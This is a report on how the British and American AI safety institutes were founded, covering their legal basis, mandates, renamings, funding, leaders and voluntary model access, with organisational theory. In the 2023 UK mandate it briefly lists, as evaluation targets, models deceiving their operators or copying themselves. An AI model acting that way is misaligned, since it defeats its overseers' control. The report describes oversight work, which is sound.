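# How national AI safety institutes were founded: legal basis, mandates and lessons from earlier agencies

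## How agencies are created and why their origins may matter

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The first two appeared in November 2023. On November 1, the Biden administration announced that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement laboratory, would set up a US AI Safety Institute, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). On November 2, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched a British AI Safety Institute at the close of an international summit at Bletchley Park.

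Neither Congress nor Parliament passed a law to create the US and UK AI safety institutes. The US Department of Commerce said in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that it was acting at the president's direction, to support duties he had given it by executive order earlier that week. British ministers converted an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into the UK institute. They described it in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a command paper, which a minister can present to Parliament without a vote. According to Bracknell News, Sunak thought that "binding requirements" on AI would probably be necessary at some point, but that this was the time to move quickly without laws.

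Both bodies have since changed their names, each under a new government. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The American center now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an order of September 29, 2026 in which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Even so, the center remains in NIST, and its tasks still include voluntary agreements with AI developers. The British minister who ordered the renaming also promised that the institute's work would not change. The choices of November 2023 may have had a lasting effect on both bodies, or later governments may have kept what they happened to like.

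### Four ways to create a public body

Governments create public bodies by statute, by executive order, by a department's own decision, or by renaming an existing center and giving it a new task. These routes differ in how much a later government can undo on its own.

| Route | Powers | Money | Choice of head | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Whatever the legislature grants, including power to compel companies | The law may authorize a spending level; in the US a separate appropriation supplies the cash | As the law prescribes, in some US cases by the president with Senate consent | The legislature |
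| Executive order | Only powers that the president or the departments already hold | Existing funds, unless the legislature votes more | The president, or an official named in the order | The same president or any successor |
| Departmental decision | Those of the host department | A share of the host's budget | The minister or department head | The host department |
| Designation of an existing center | The center's own, plus any that the designating authority adds | The center's existing funds, often with a new grant | Usually the head already in post | The designating authority can withdraw the title, though the center may continue |

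A bill text of June 22, 2026 from the House Science Committee (2026) uses typical statutory wording. The Secretary of Commerce "shall establish" a center on artificial intelligence inside NIST within 60 days of enactment, under a name set in the bill. "Shall" means that the secretary would have to create the center, and a later secretary could not rename it without going back to Congress. A statute protects a body's legal existence better than its work, because Congress can keep the body in law but give it little or no money.

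A president can move faster but can only direct officials to use authority that Congress or the Constitution has already granted. The Biden order of 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of very large models to report to the government. Trump's renaming order was similarly limited. As Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* (2026), it directs agencies to adopt the new term but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. A 1944 rule known as the Russell Amendment also bars a US agency more than a year old, including one created by presidential order, from continuing to spend unless Congress has specifically appropriated money for it or authorized its spending. A small unit inside an established laboratory largely avoids this problem because the laboratory has its own appropriation.

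Both AI institutes were created by departmental decisions, though the American department had a president's backing. The departments could therefore choose leaders, assign functions and change course easily. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, named the first American director herself (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). British ministers kept the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, and divided its functions as they saw fit. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that safety research and evaluation went to the institute, while the search for new uses of AI in the public sector stayed with the department. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's new name at a security conference in Munich on February 14, 2025, and wrote to the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee about it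 ten days later (Kyle, 2025).

British practice puts some pressure on ministers to legislate eventually. A 1932 understanding between the Treasury and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee holds that a department's continuing functions should normally rest on a specific statute, not only on the annual vote of money. But a body that does research and gives advice can often rely on its department's existing broad powers, though it has no power to compel. The testing arrangement that companies accepted at Bletchley was voluntary, and a departmental decision could not have made it compulsory.

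Designation is the quickest route where a suitable center exists. In 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The government gets trained staff and working equipment on the first day. It also gets the habits of an organization founded for an earlier purpose.

### Imprinting

Political scientists have measured whether legal form affects how long agencies survive. Imprinting concerns what an agency is like while it exists. The term comes from the study of animals. In the 1930s, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz described how newly hatched goslings attach themselves to the first moving thing they meet during a short window, and stay attached to it. The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe made a comparable argument about organizations, without using the term, in a 1965 handbook chapter, "Social Structure and Organizations".

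Stinchcombe noticed that organizations of a given type tend to appear in bursts. Founders use the technology, law, and sources of labor and capital available in their period, and the type then often keeps its structure for decades. In a later version of the essay, *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), he argued that the history of organizational forms determines some aspects of their present structure. He supported this mainly by comparing American industries by the era in which they arose. In mid-twentieth-century census figures, industries older than the factory still relied heavily on self-employed people and unpaid relatives, whereas industries from the railroad age and later had salaried managers and large clerical staffs.

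Stinchcombe recognized that this pattern has more than one explanation. An old form may survive because it is still the best way to do the job, because tradition, vested interests and ideology protect it, or because the organization has no competitors that could take advantage of its being out of date. If the form is still the best, the present task is enough to explain it, and the founding date adds nothing. Farms, for example, may have relied on family labor in 1950 because it suited farming. Government laboratories seldom face a competitor that could put them out of business, so an outdated habit could last longer there than in a firm. However, Stinchcombe compared whole industries, and applying his argument to a single agency requires a further step.

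Stinchcombe's definition of an organization also makes it hard to say when the British institute was founded. *Social structure and organizations* (Stinchcombe, 2000, a reprint of the 1965 chapter) excludes arrangements that people make "on the spur of the moment" for a specific short-run purpose, such as a candidate's campaign committee. The 2023 taskforce looks rather like such an arrangement. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers said that the institute would put the taskforce "on a permanent footing", which would date the founding to November. But the institute kept the taskforce's chair, advisory board and four months of team-building work, so any events that permanently shaped it may have happened before it had its name.

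In *Imprinting* (2013), Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the research that had grown out of Stinchcombe's chapter and defined the concept more strictly. Under their definition, there must be a brief sensitive period when the organization is unusually open to outside influence and takes on features that reflect its surroundings. Those features must then persist after the surroundings have changed significantly.

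The requirement of a sensitive period excludes slow adaptation over an organization's whole life, but the period need not be the founding. Marquis and Tilcsik allow for later periods of upheaval that also have lasting effects, so an organization can keep features from several periods. The American center may be such a case. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the events of June 2025 as a renaming with a change of focus, as did SSTI, an organization that follows innovation policy. NIST wrote on its website that the institute was "re-established". If NIST's word is right, the center had a second founding, under a government with quite different aims, and some of its present features may date from then.

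A feature must reflect the conditions in which the institute was founded, so age alone is not enough. An institute may always have had its offices on the same street, but that address doesn't reflect the politics of 2023. A better candidate is the British institute's founding mission, to prevent surprise from "rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Ministers wrote that a year after the release of ChatGPT, which their command paper called a "Sputnik moment". Persistence can be tested only once the conditions at founding have changed, as they did in both countries when voters replaced the founding governments in 2024.

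### Path dependence and present politics

Writers often conflate imprinting with path dependence, in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely. The textbook illustration is an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. After *n* draws the urn holds *n* + 2 balls, and if *r* of them are red, the chance of drawing red next is *r*/(*n* + 2). The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one, and the earliest draws influence that value most.

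Nothing outside the urn predicts the result, whereas someone who knew the conditions of an agency's founding could have predicted an imprinted feature. An imprinted feature also needs no growing reward to persist. Suppose that a testing institute's first project happens to be on hacking. It hires security specialists and writes software for them, companies learn what the testers will ask for, and each further test on hacking costs less than a first test on anything else. That is path dependence, and it could just as well begin in the institute's third year. If instead the founders chose hacking because ministers in 2023 were worried about it, and the staff still favored it after their software had become useless and the worry had passed, that would look like imprinting. The two can work together, with the founding environment deciding the first few draws from the urn.

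A simpler view is that agencies do what the people who currently control their budgets and appointments want, regardless of how the agencies were founded. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued for this view in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), a study of the US Federal Trade Commission. They found that the commission's choice of cases followed the preferences of the congressional subcommittees that oversaw it. They also found that the commission retreated from its 1970s activism, which many observers had seen as a sign of a bureaucracy out of control, at the end of the decade, after the membership of those subcommittees had changed.

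The renamings fit this view fairly well. At the launch in 2023, the British government told the institute to explore all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of human control. In February 2025 the next government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth, still the chair, said then that the focus had been on security "from the start". The public remit had plainly been wider, though he may well be right about where the scientists spent their time. In the United States, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists among the center's tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The American announcement of 2023 included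 no such task and spoke of aligning work with similar institutes in allied countries.

### Reputation and autonomy

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has argued that some agencies can hold out for long against the politicians above them because of their reputations, which would mean that present politics does not explain everything agencies do. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he called an agency autonomous when it consistently acts in ways that neither politicians nor organized interests prefer, but that they cannot or will not overturn. This definition does not require legal independence, so an agency deep inside a department can qualify.

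In Carpenter's account, officials first acquire an ability that politicians lack and use it to try something new on a small scale. The trial wins supporters, ideally from groups with little else in common, so that no single party or industry can claim the agency as its own. Politicians then start to defer to the agency, because overruling it would lose them votes or allies. Carpenter's main example is the US Post Office, which between 1890 and the First World War began delivering mail to farms and closed many of the small "fourth-class" post offices that parties had used to reward their supporters. The Department of Agriculture gained similar freedom, but the Department of the Interior did not, although it answered to the same presidents and Congresses. Carpenter attributes the difference to Interior's weaker capacities and reputation.

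Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define organizational reputation as a set of beliefs about an organization's capacities, intentions, history and mission, held across a network of multiple audiences. Carpenter separates four dimensions of it:

- Performance: whether the agency does its job and gets results.
- Morality: whether it is honest and humane, and protects the people it exists to protect.
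- Technical skill: whether its staff have the expertise for the work, whatever the results so far.
- Legal procedure: whether it follows proper rules in reaching its decisions, good or bad.

An agency can be strong on one dimension and weak on another, and what pleases one audience may put off another. Engineers might admire a testing institute for its technical skill while the public doubts its honesty because it depends on the companies' goodwill. The British announcement of 2025 showed some of this tension. Ministers presented a tougher security institute and, in the same press release, a new agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. The institute evaluates Anthropic's models. Legal procedure is probably the hardest dimension for an institute without a statute, since it has few formal procedures of its own that outsiders could check.

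Samuel Kernell, another political scientist, disputes the Post Office case. He argues that Congress wanted the village post offices gone and let the Post Office close them to hide its own role. The notes on the dispute at adambrown.info, a collection of political science summaries, describe his evidence as persuasive. Carpenter replies that only reputation explains all the important changes in the postal system in those years, including rural delivery. Their disagreement points to a problem with any study of autonomy, because an agency that nobody overrules may be too well regarded to overrule, or it may be doing exactly what the politicians who oversee it want.

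### Telling the explanations apart

The same problem affects imprinting. The British and American bodies still test AI models, but this is weak evidence of imprinting because the governments of 2025 and 2026 also wanted models tested, if for somewhat different reasons. Resistance to a new government would not be enough evidence by itself either. A well-regarded institute might resist because companies and scientists would protest at any interference, but that resistance should weaken once those supporters lose interest. A path-dependent institute should likewise change direction once its accumulated tools and contacts lose their value.

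To count as evidence for imprinting, a feature of an institute must therefore reflect the particular conditions of its founding and continue after those conditions have gone. It must also continue even though the current government would prefer something else and no law, money, sunk investment or outside support holds it in place. An institute whose remit, staffing and published work all moved soon after each change of government, in the direction the new government wanted, would be evidence against imprinting.

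## The United Kingdom: a directorate created by ministers

The British institute grew out of a project with a broader and more commercial purpose. In April 2023, Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are large AI models that can be adapted to many tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own capability in these models, use them in public services and make sure they were safe. They modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which had brought in outside experts to buy Covid-19 vaccines faster than normal government processes could have.

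Safety became more prominent over the summer. In June, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government early or priority access to their models, and ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Two months earlier, Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow their race toward "God-like AI". In September, ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, using "frontier" as the industry does, to mean the most capable current models. On October 26, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced that the government would set up an AI safety institute.

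When the UK government converted the taskforce on November 2, it left the department to strengthen Britain's AI capabilities and look for public-sector uses. The aims that had come first in April had therefore lasted about six months. If there was a sensitive period in which circumstances could shape this body, it probably ran from April to November 2023, and by the end the body was quite different from the one ministers had created.

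### What a directorate can do

The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate, or administrative division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate has no legal personality, so it can't own property, sign a contract or go to court in its own name. The legal person is the Secretary of State, whose office the law treats as a corporation that continues when the minister changes. Officials make most decisions in the minister's name, as the Court of Appeal allowed in the *Carltona* case of 1943. The institute's agreements with companies are therefore the government's agreements. One of them, with Google DeepMind, is a memorandum of understanding on research, which normally records what both sides intend without giving either a right to enforce it.

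Ministers did not need a law to set up a directorate and would not need one to close it. By contrast, a 2022 act of Parliament made the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, a separate legal person and barred ministers from dissolving it for ten years.

Ministers still need some legal power for whatever a directorate does. Most of their powers come from statutes, and a few come from the royal prerogative, which is what remains of the monarch's own authority over matters such as treaties and passports. Lawyers disagree about whether there is a third source. In 1945, Sir Granville Ram, the head of the office that drafts the government's bills, advised in a memorandum that a minister could do anything on the Crown's behalf that the Crown itself could do, unless a statute prevented it. Because the Crown is a legal person, later governments took this to mean that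 ministers could do ordinary things such as hire staff, rent offices, buy computers, run experiments and publish the results without a specific power from Parliament. This view became known as the Ram doctrine, although the government did not publish the memorandum until 2003.

Critics object to the comparison with a private person, who may act on a whim, because a government has to act for public purposes, treat people fairly and respect their rights. It also has far more money and influence than any individual, so people may find even its informal requests hard to refuse. The House of Lords Constitution Committee concluded in 2013 that the label "Ram doctrine" misdescribed the law and that ministers should stop using it. The courts have accepted narrower powers. In *New London College*, also in 2013, Lord Sumption wrote in the Supreme Court that the Crown has general administrative powers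 to carry on the ordinary business of government, though another judge, Lord Carnwath, was reluctant to rely on them.

This dispute matters less for the AI institute than for some other bodies, because the institute tests a model with its owner's consent, as any private laboratory could. But even on the widest reading of Ram's advice, ministers can do only what a private citizen can, so they would need a statute to order a company to hand over a model. The courts settled this principle in *Entick v Carrington* (1765), when they held that the king's messengers had no right to search a writer's house and take his papers without a law that allowed it.

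Parliament approves each department's spending every year in large blocks, so MPs do not vote separately on the institute's money. In 2023 ministers placed its funding within a government research budget due to reach £20 billion. The taskforce's initial £100 million would have been 0.5% of that.

Under the 1932 concordat with the Public Accounts Committee, this annual vote is not normally enough to support a lasting function. The Treasury's guidance to departments makes exceptions, roughly for activities that last no more than two years or cost less than about £2 million a year. The institute is well beyond both limits. Ministers cited no statute in the founding paper, but they could probably have relied on the Science and Technology Act 1965, which lets the Secretary of State pay for scientific research and for spreading its results. The department regularly makes grants under it. The concordat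 is also an understanding that no court would enforce. If a department ignored it, the likely penalty would be a critical report from the auditor and an uncomfortable hearing before MPs.

### The mandate of 2023

In the founding paper, the UK government gave the institute three initial functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Evaluation had four priorities. Testers would look for "dual-use" capabilities that could help someone commit cybercrime or make a chemical or biological weapon, and for effects on society such as bias, manipulation and damage to democracy. They would also try to break developers' safeguards, and look for abilities that might lead humans to lose control of a model, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

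Ministers justified a public body partly by claiming that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", since these require very sensitive knowledge. This is convincing for some kinds of weapon, because a tester can't judge a model's advice on building one without knowing what good advice would look like, and governments keep that secret. It is less convincing for safeguards or manipulation, which outside researchers can study with ordinary access to a model. For those subjects, ministers argued separately that most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results.

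According to the paper, the institute is "not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions, and its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests. If the testers found something alarming, they could tell the company and the government. Ministers hoped that companies would then act, and wrote that they were still developing processes for this.

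Ministers were equally tentative about access. The companies had promised the taskforce access, and the government wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. Britain had once before relied on companies' consent to vet a risky product, when a voluntary committee reviewed new drugs in the 1960s.

### The renaming of 2025

The institute's renaming in February 2025 was the first public change to this mandate. Kyle (2025) set out what the new name meant in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament. The institute would open a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. It would also take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models, which anyone can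 download and run.

The meaning of "security" had changed since 2023, when ministers defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers, such as thieves who might copy a model. Kyle used it to mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI, and his examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also included the risk of harm "from the models themselves", citing the International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The fear of losing control of AI, which had been prominent at Bletchley, therefore remained after the change of government and name.

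Bias and discrimination were no longer subjects for the institute. Kyle said that the team's work had never centered on them and that other parts of his department dealt with them, through a competition for methods of reducing bias and through work on AI assurance, which means checking AI systems for their users. His first claim, like Hogarth's remark that the focus had been on security all along, is hard to reconcile with the founding paper. But one of Kyle's critics, Ayesha Bhatti, also wrote in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the institute had always focused primarily on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats. Bhatti speaks for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors faster adoption of AI, and had no reason to help the minister.

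Bhatti complained that Kyle had changed too little. She argued that the summit in Paris earlier that month had shown China, France and the United States turning toward adoption, and that Britain should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to collect good practice in using AI. She said that replacing "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name only drew attention to its limited relevance. The taskforce of April 2023 had been closer to what she wanted.

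The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, had the opposite worry. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the defense partnership as a sign that the government was turning to using frontier AI in the armed forces and intelligence services. She argued that attackers can manipulate such systems or extract the sensitive data used to train them, and she welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these weaknesses. But she feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would let unready systems into military use with official approval, and she wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

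Kyle's statement does not fully support the first part of Khlaaf's reading. He described the defense laboratory as a partner in studying how criminals and hostile groups might misuse AI, and he did not ask the institute to approve military systems. The founding paper had also promised to draw on defense and intelligence expertise, so the partnership was less of a change than it seemed. Her point about industry is harder to dispute, because Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies. The institute had no legal power to demand models, so it had little choice but to rely on those partnerships.

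Outside observers disagree about how the mandate changed. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its database of national AI policies, describes the renaming as broadening the mandate to include cyber threats and hostile uses of AI, but the 2023 paper already covered both. The new mandate added work with the Home Office on ordinary crime and dropped bias.

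Some of the work on social effects continued under other headings. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed "human influence" and "societal resilience" among its research areas, and its researchers have published large experiments in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. Persuasion had been on the 2023 list both as a weapon and as a social harm. Imprinting would predict this continuity, but the persuasion research could equally have survived because no minister has objected to it. A single announcement removed bias research, which a minister wanted gone, from the public remit.

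### When access depends on goodwill

Voluntary access has served the institute well for most of its life. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. They also note that several other national institutes and independent testers now use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Companies that cooperate get free expert criticism, some of it based on knowledge they couldn't obtain elsewhere, and can tell customers and politicians that a government has examined their products. They also risk little, because the testers can't block a release.

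The weakness of the arrangement showed in September 2026, when the White House was reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carried the report, a Reuters account of a Politico story. The White House reportedly wanted to make sure that American computer systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time within a month, so the institute's access had begun to falter before the request became public.

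The companies' promises of access did not help, because they had never been binding. British ministers could only object and wait. On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the decision as a softer American stance on international AI safety efforts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Though short for a research program, that can be a long time for pre-deployment evaluation, because a developer may release a model within weeks of finishing it.

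A British law might not have prevented this. Parliament could make access a condition of offering a model to British customers, but the companies might have responded to a contrary request from their own government by delaying their British release, which would still have left the testers without a model. A legal duty would at least have given the companies something to lose by refusing and a reason to press the White House for an exception, both of which they lacked in September.

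Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of firms that test AI systems, by maintaining common tools and drafting requirements for the firms. The national accreditation body would certify firms that met those requirements. They also suggest research on verification, meaning ways to check what an AI developer has done without taking its word for it. They acknowledge that supporting this industry would go beyond the institute's present remit and would need a deliberate political decision. The lack of a statute is an advantage here, because a minister could widen the remit quickly. They advise against turning the institute into a research funder, although it already offers more than £15 million in grants.

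### The promise of a statute

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto commitment to binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said at a *Financial Times* conference that he would legislate within the next year. The bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a state body that ministers don't run day to day. Three months later he renamed the institute in a statement that mentioned neither plan. In mid-November 2026, two years after Kyle's promise, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still had no legal power to compel access and that only legislation would change this.

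The government's position in the fall of 2026 was that it might legislate, but not yet. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in Andy Burnham's new government, told an audience at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). His reason was that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human abilities. He argued that the country lacked the power supply and data centers to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a technology lawyer quoted by Breese, thought Narayan was overstating the position. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a prohibition.

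The institute needs access to models that companies build in the United States. Even if Narayan were right about copyright, a ban on building such models in Britain would not provide that access.

Narayan sounded more willing on October 12, the day after the report of the American reversal. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that the government would not rely on law alone. He compared the present with 1833, when the first four factory inspectors took up their posts because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. His reading of the history is fair, but the comparison also weakens his case, because the act that created the inspectors gave them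 a right to enter the mills, while the institute has experts but so far no right of entry.

Parliament had begun to press the point by then. On October 13 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from four AI companies and finally from the institute itself, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in British law and policy on AI. One was the "lack of statutory powers for model access", and others concerned independent verification of companies' safety claims, incident reporting, and a power to stop dangerous activity. The committee can only make recommendations, but ministers can't dismiss its report as opposition politics, because seven of its eleven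 members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party.

The phrase "statutory footing" covers at least two reforms, and the government could carry out either without the other. Parliament could give the Secretary of State a power to demand models and leave the institute where it is, because officials in the directorate could use the power in the minister's name. That would solve the access problem without making the institute more independent. Alternatively, Parliament could make the institute a separate legal person with a protected budget and its own board but no power over companies. The scientists would then be freer of ministers but would still depend just as much on OpenAI and Anthropic for access. Kyle's 2024 plan would have done both. The committee's item on model access concerns only the power to demand models, which could also go to a new regulator, with the institute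 as its technical adviser.

### Money, staff and leaders

The institute has been well funded even without a statute. In 2023 ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show a continuing need. This promise could not bind a later Parliament, but the next two governments broadly kept it. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year, much more than its American counterpart has had, and priority access to large public computing facilities. It had more than 100 technical staff, many of whom had come from AI companies and universities.

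The government pledged more money after the alarms of that fall. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that it would invest an additional £120 million in the institute, nearly two years' funding at the existing rate, and another £100 million in a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the wider package mainly as a plan to spread the benefits of AI and help British AI companies grow, with protection from threats as its third aim.

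The institute's leadership changed several times in 2026. In mid-year its interim director was Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Hogarth was still the chair. At the end of September, Jade Leung stepped down as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cited personal circumstances and announced that she would stay on as vice-chair. By November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell had replaced Beaumont as directors. They signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), published on the institute's website on November 30. Civil servants seldom write to a prime minister in public, and because the institute has no legal existence of its own, its directors would have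 little protection if he objected.

Several of these people have been involved since the beginning. De Zoete advised Sunak on AI in 2023, when the government was building up the taskforce. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott, an earlier director of the institute, now leads a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 one, in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. Leung advises the new taskforce on security. Under three prime ministers, people who helped to set up or run the institute have also worked close to the head of government. This probably gives the institute some of the influence over other departments that a statute might provide, but it also means that the institute's standing depends on whether the next prime minister wants to listen to them.

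## The United States, 2023 to 2025: an institute inside NIST

The text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as printed in the Federal Register, never mentions the American institute, though news reports often trace the institute to it. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), for instance, described the institute as established under the order. President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. In it he gave NIST only tasks, even though he established a White House council on AI and told the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an advisory board on AI safety and security.

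### An order, a department and a laboratory

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through" NIST's director, 270 days to publish guidelines for developing AI safely, extend NIST's existing guidance on AI risks to cover generative AI, and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities. NIST also had to write procedures by then for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. These are normal jobs for a standards laboratory, and Biden did not ask NIST to test companies' models itself. He asked the Department of Energy to build the tools for checking whether models could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

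The Department of Commerce (2023) added that job two days later, when it announced that the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The president had given NIST some work on AI, but it was the department that decided, with his approval, that NIST should do it through a new institute with a wider role.

NIST could take on that role because Congress had already given it suitable powers. Its founding act of 1901, which Congress has amended many times, lets it research measurement and work with industry on standards. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 added a section on AI, which directs NIST to support voluntary standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, including ways to test for bias. The section also lets the director fund research and sign contracts and cooperative agreements. Congress enacted it on January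 1, 2021, as part of a defense bill, almost three years before Biden's order, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*.

These laws let NIST study, test and advise, but not give orders to companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, calls the 2020 act arguably the most expansive federal law on AI and adds that no federal law has created broad powers to regulate the technology.

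Biden did include one compulsory measure in the order, but he gave it to the Secretary of Commerce directly. She was to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their training of the largest models, their protection of those models from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Until the department set its own threshold, this covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The tests were to follow NIST's guidance once it existed, which would have given the institute's technical advice some indirect force. However, companies only had to report their own results and didn't have to give the government a model to test.

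### November 2023 or February 2024

Accounts of the institute give two founding dates. On November 1, 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the Bletchley summit that the United States would launch an institute. Rappler reported that she also promised a formal partnership with its British counterpart and said she would ask many in the audience to join a consortium. In February 2024, she named the first director and chief technology officer, and Nextgov dates the launch to that month.

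The government's own wording was also inconsistent. In its notice of the February appointments, NIST wrote that the institute "will be established" and, two sentences later, that it "was established". The simplest explanation is that the department decided on and announced the institute in November, and the institute began to operate as an organization in February. An act of Congress would have set a definite date, but a unit inside a department exists from whenever the department starts to treat it as existing.

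The later date is probably more useful for studying imprinting. Raimondo's announcement gave the American institute a name and a set of tasks, but the people who would build the organization arrived during 2024. The British institute, by contrast, inherited a chair and a working team from its taskforce.

### The first mandate and the people who carried it out

In November 2023 the department gave the institute three jobs: to help write standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, to help write standards for showing whether content came from an AI, and to give researchers facilities to test for emerging risks. British ministers had listed evaluation first among their institute's jobs. The American emphasis on standards reflects the host body, and Raimondo said at the time that the institute would build on NIST's long history of developing them.

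The institute's first leaders came from the White House and NIST, the two places that had produced its mandate. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, had been a White House economic adviser and had worked on Biden's order. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was a NIST scientist who had led the agency's work on AI risk management.

Raimondo appointed five more people that spring, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The most important for the institute's later work was Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who was to design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities that might threaten national security. At OpenAI, Christiano had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research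 Center, a nonprofit, and launched a project that became METR, an independent evaluator of companies' models. His appointment made it clear that the institute would test models itself as well as write testing guidance for companies.

The others focused more on running the institute and dealing with outsiders. Adam Russell, who had managed research programs for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, became chief vision officer. Mara Quintero Campbell moved from another part of the Commerce Department to run operations. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, was to bring in the views of civil society organizations, and Mark Latonero, previously at the White House and NIST, led work with other countries. In Carpenter's terms, Raimondo was trying to build a reputation with several audiences at once.

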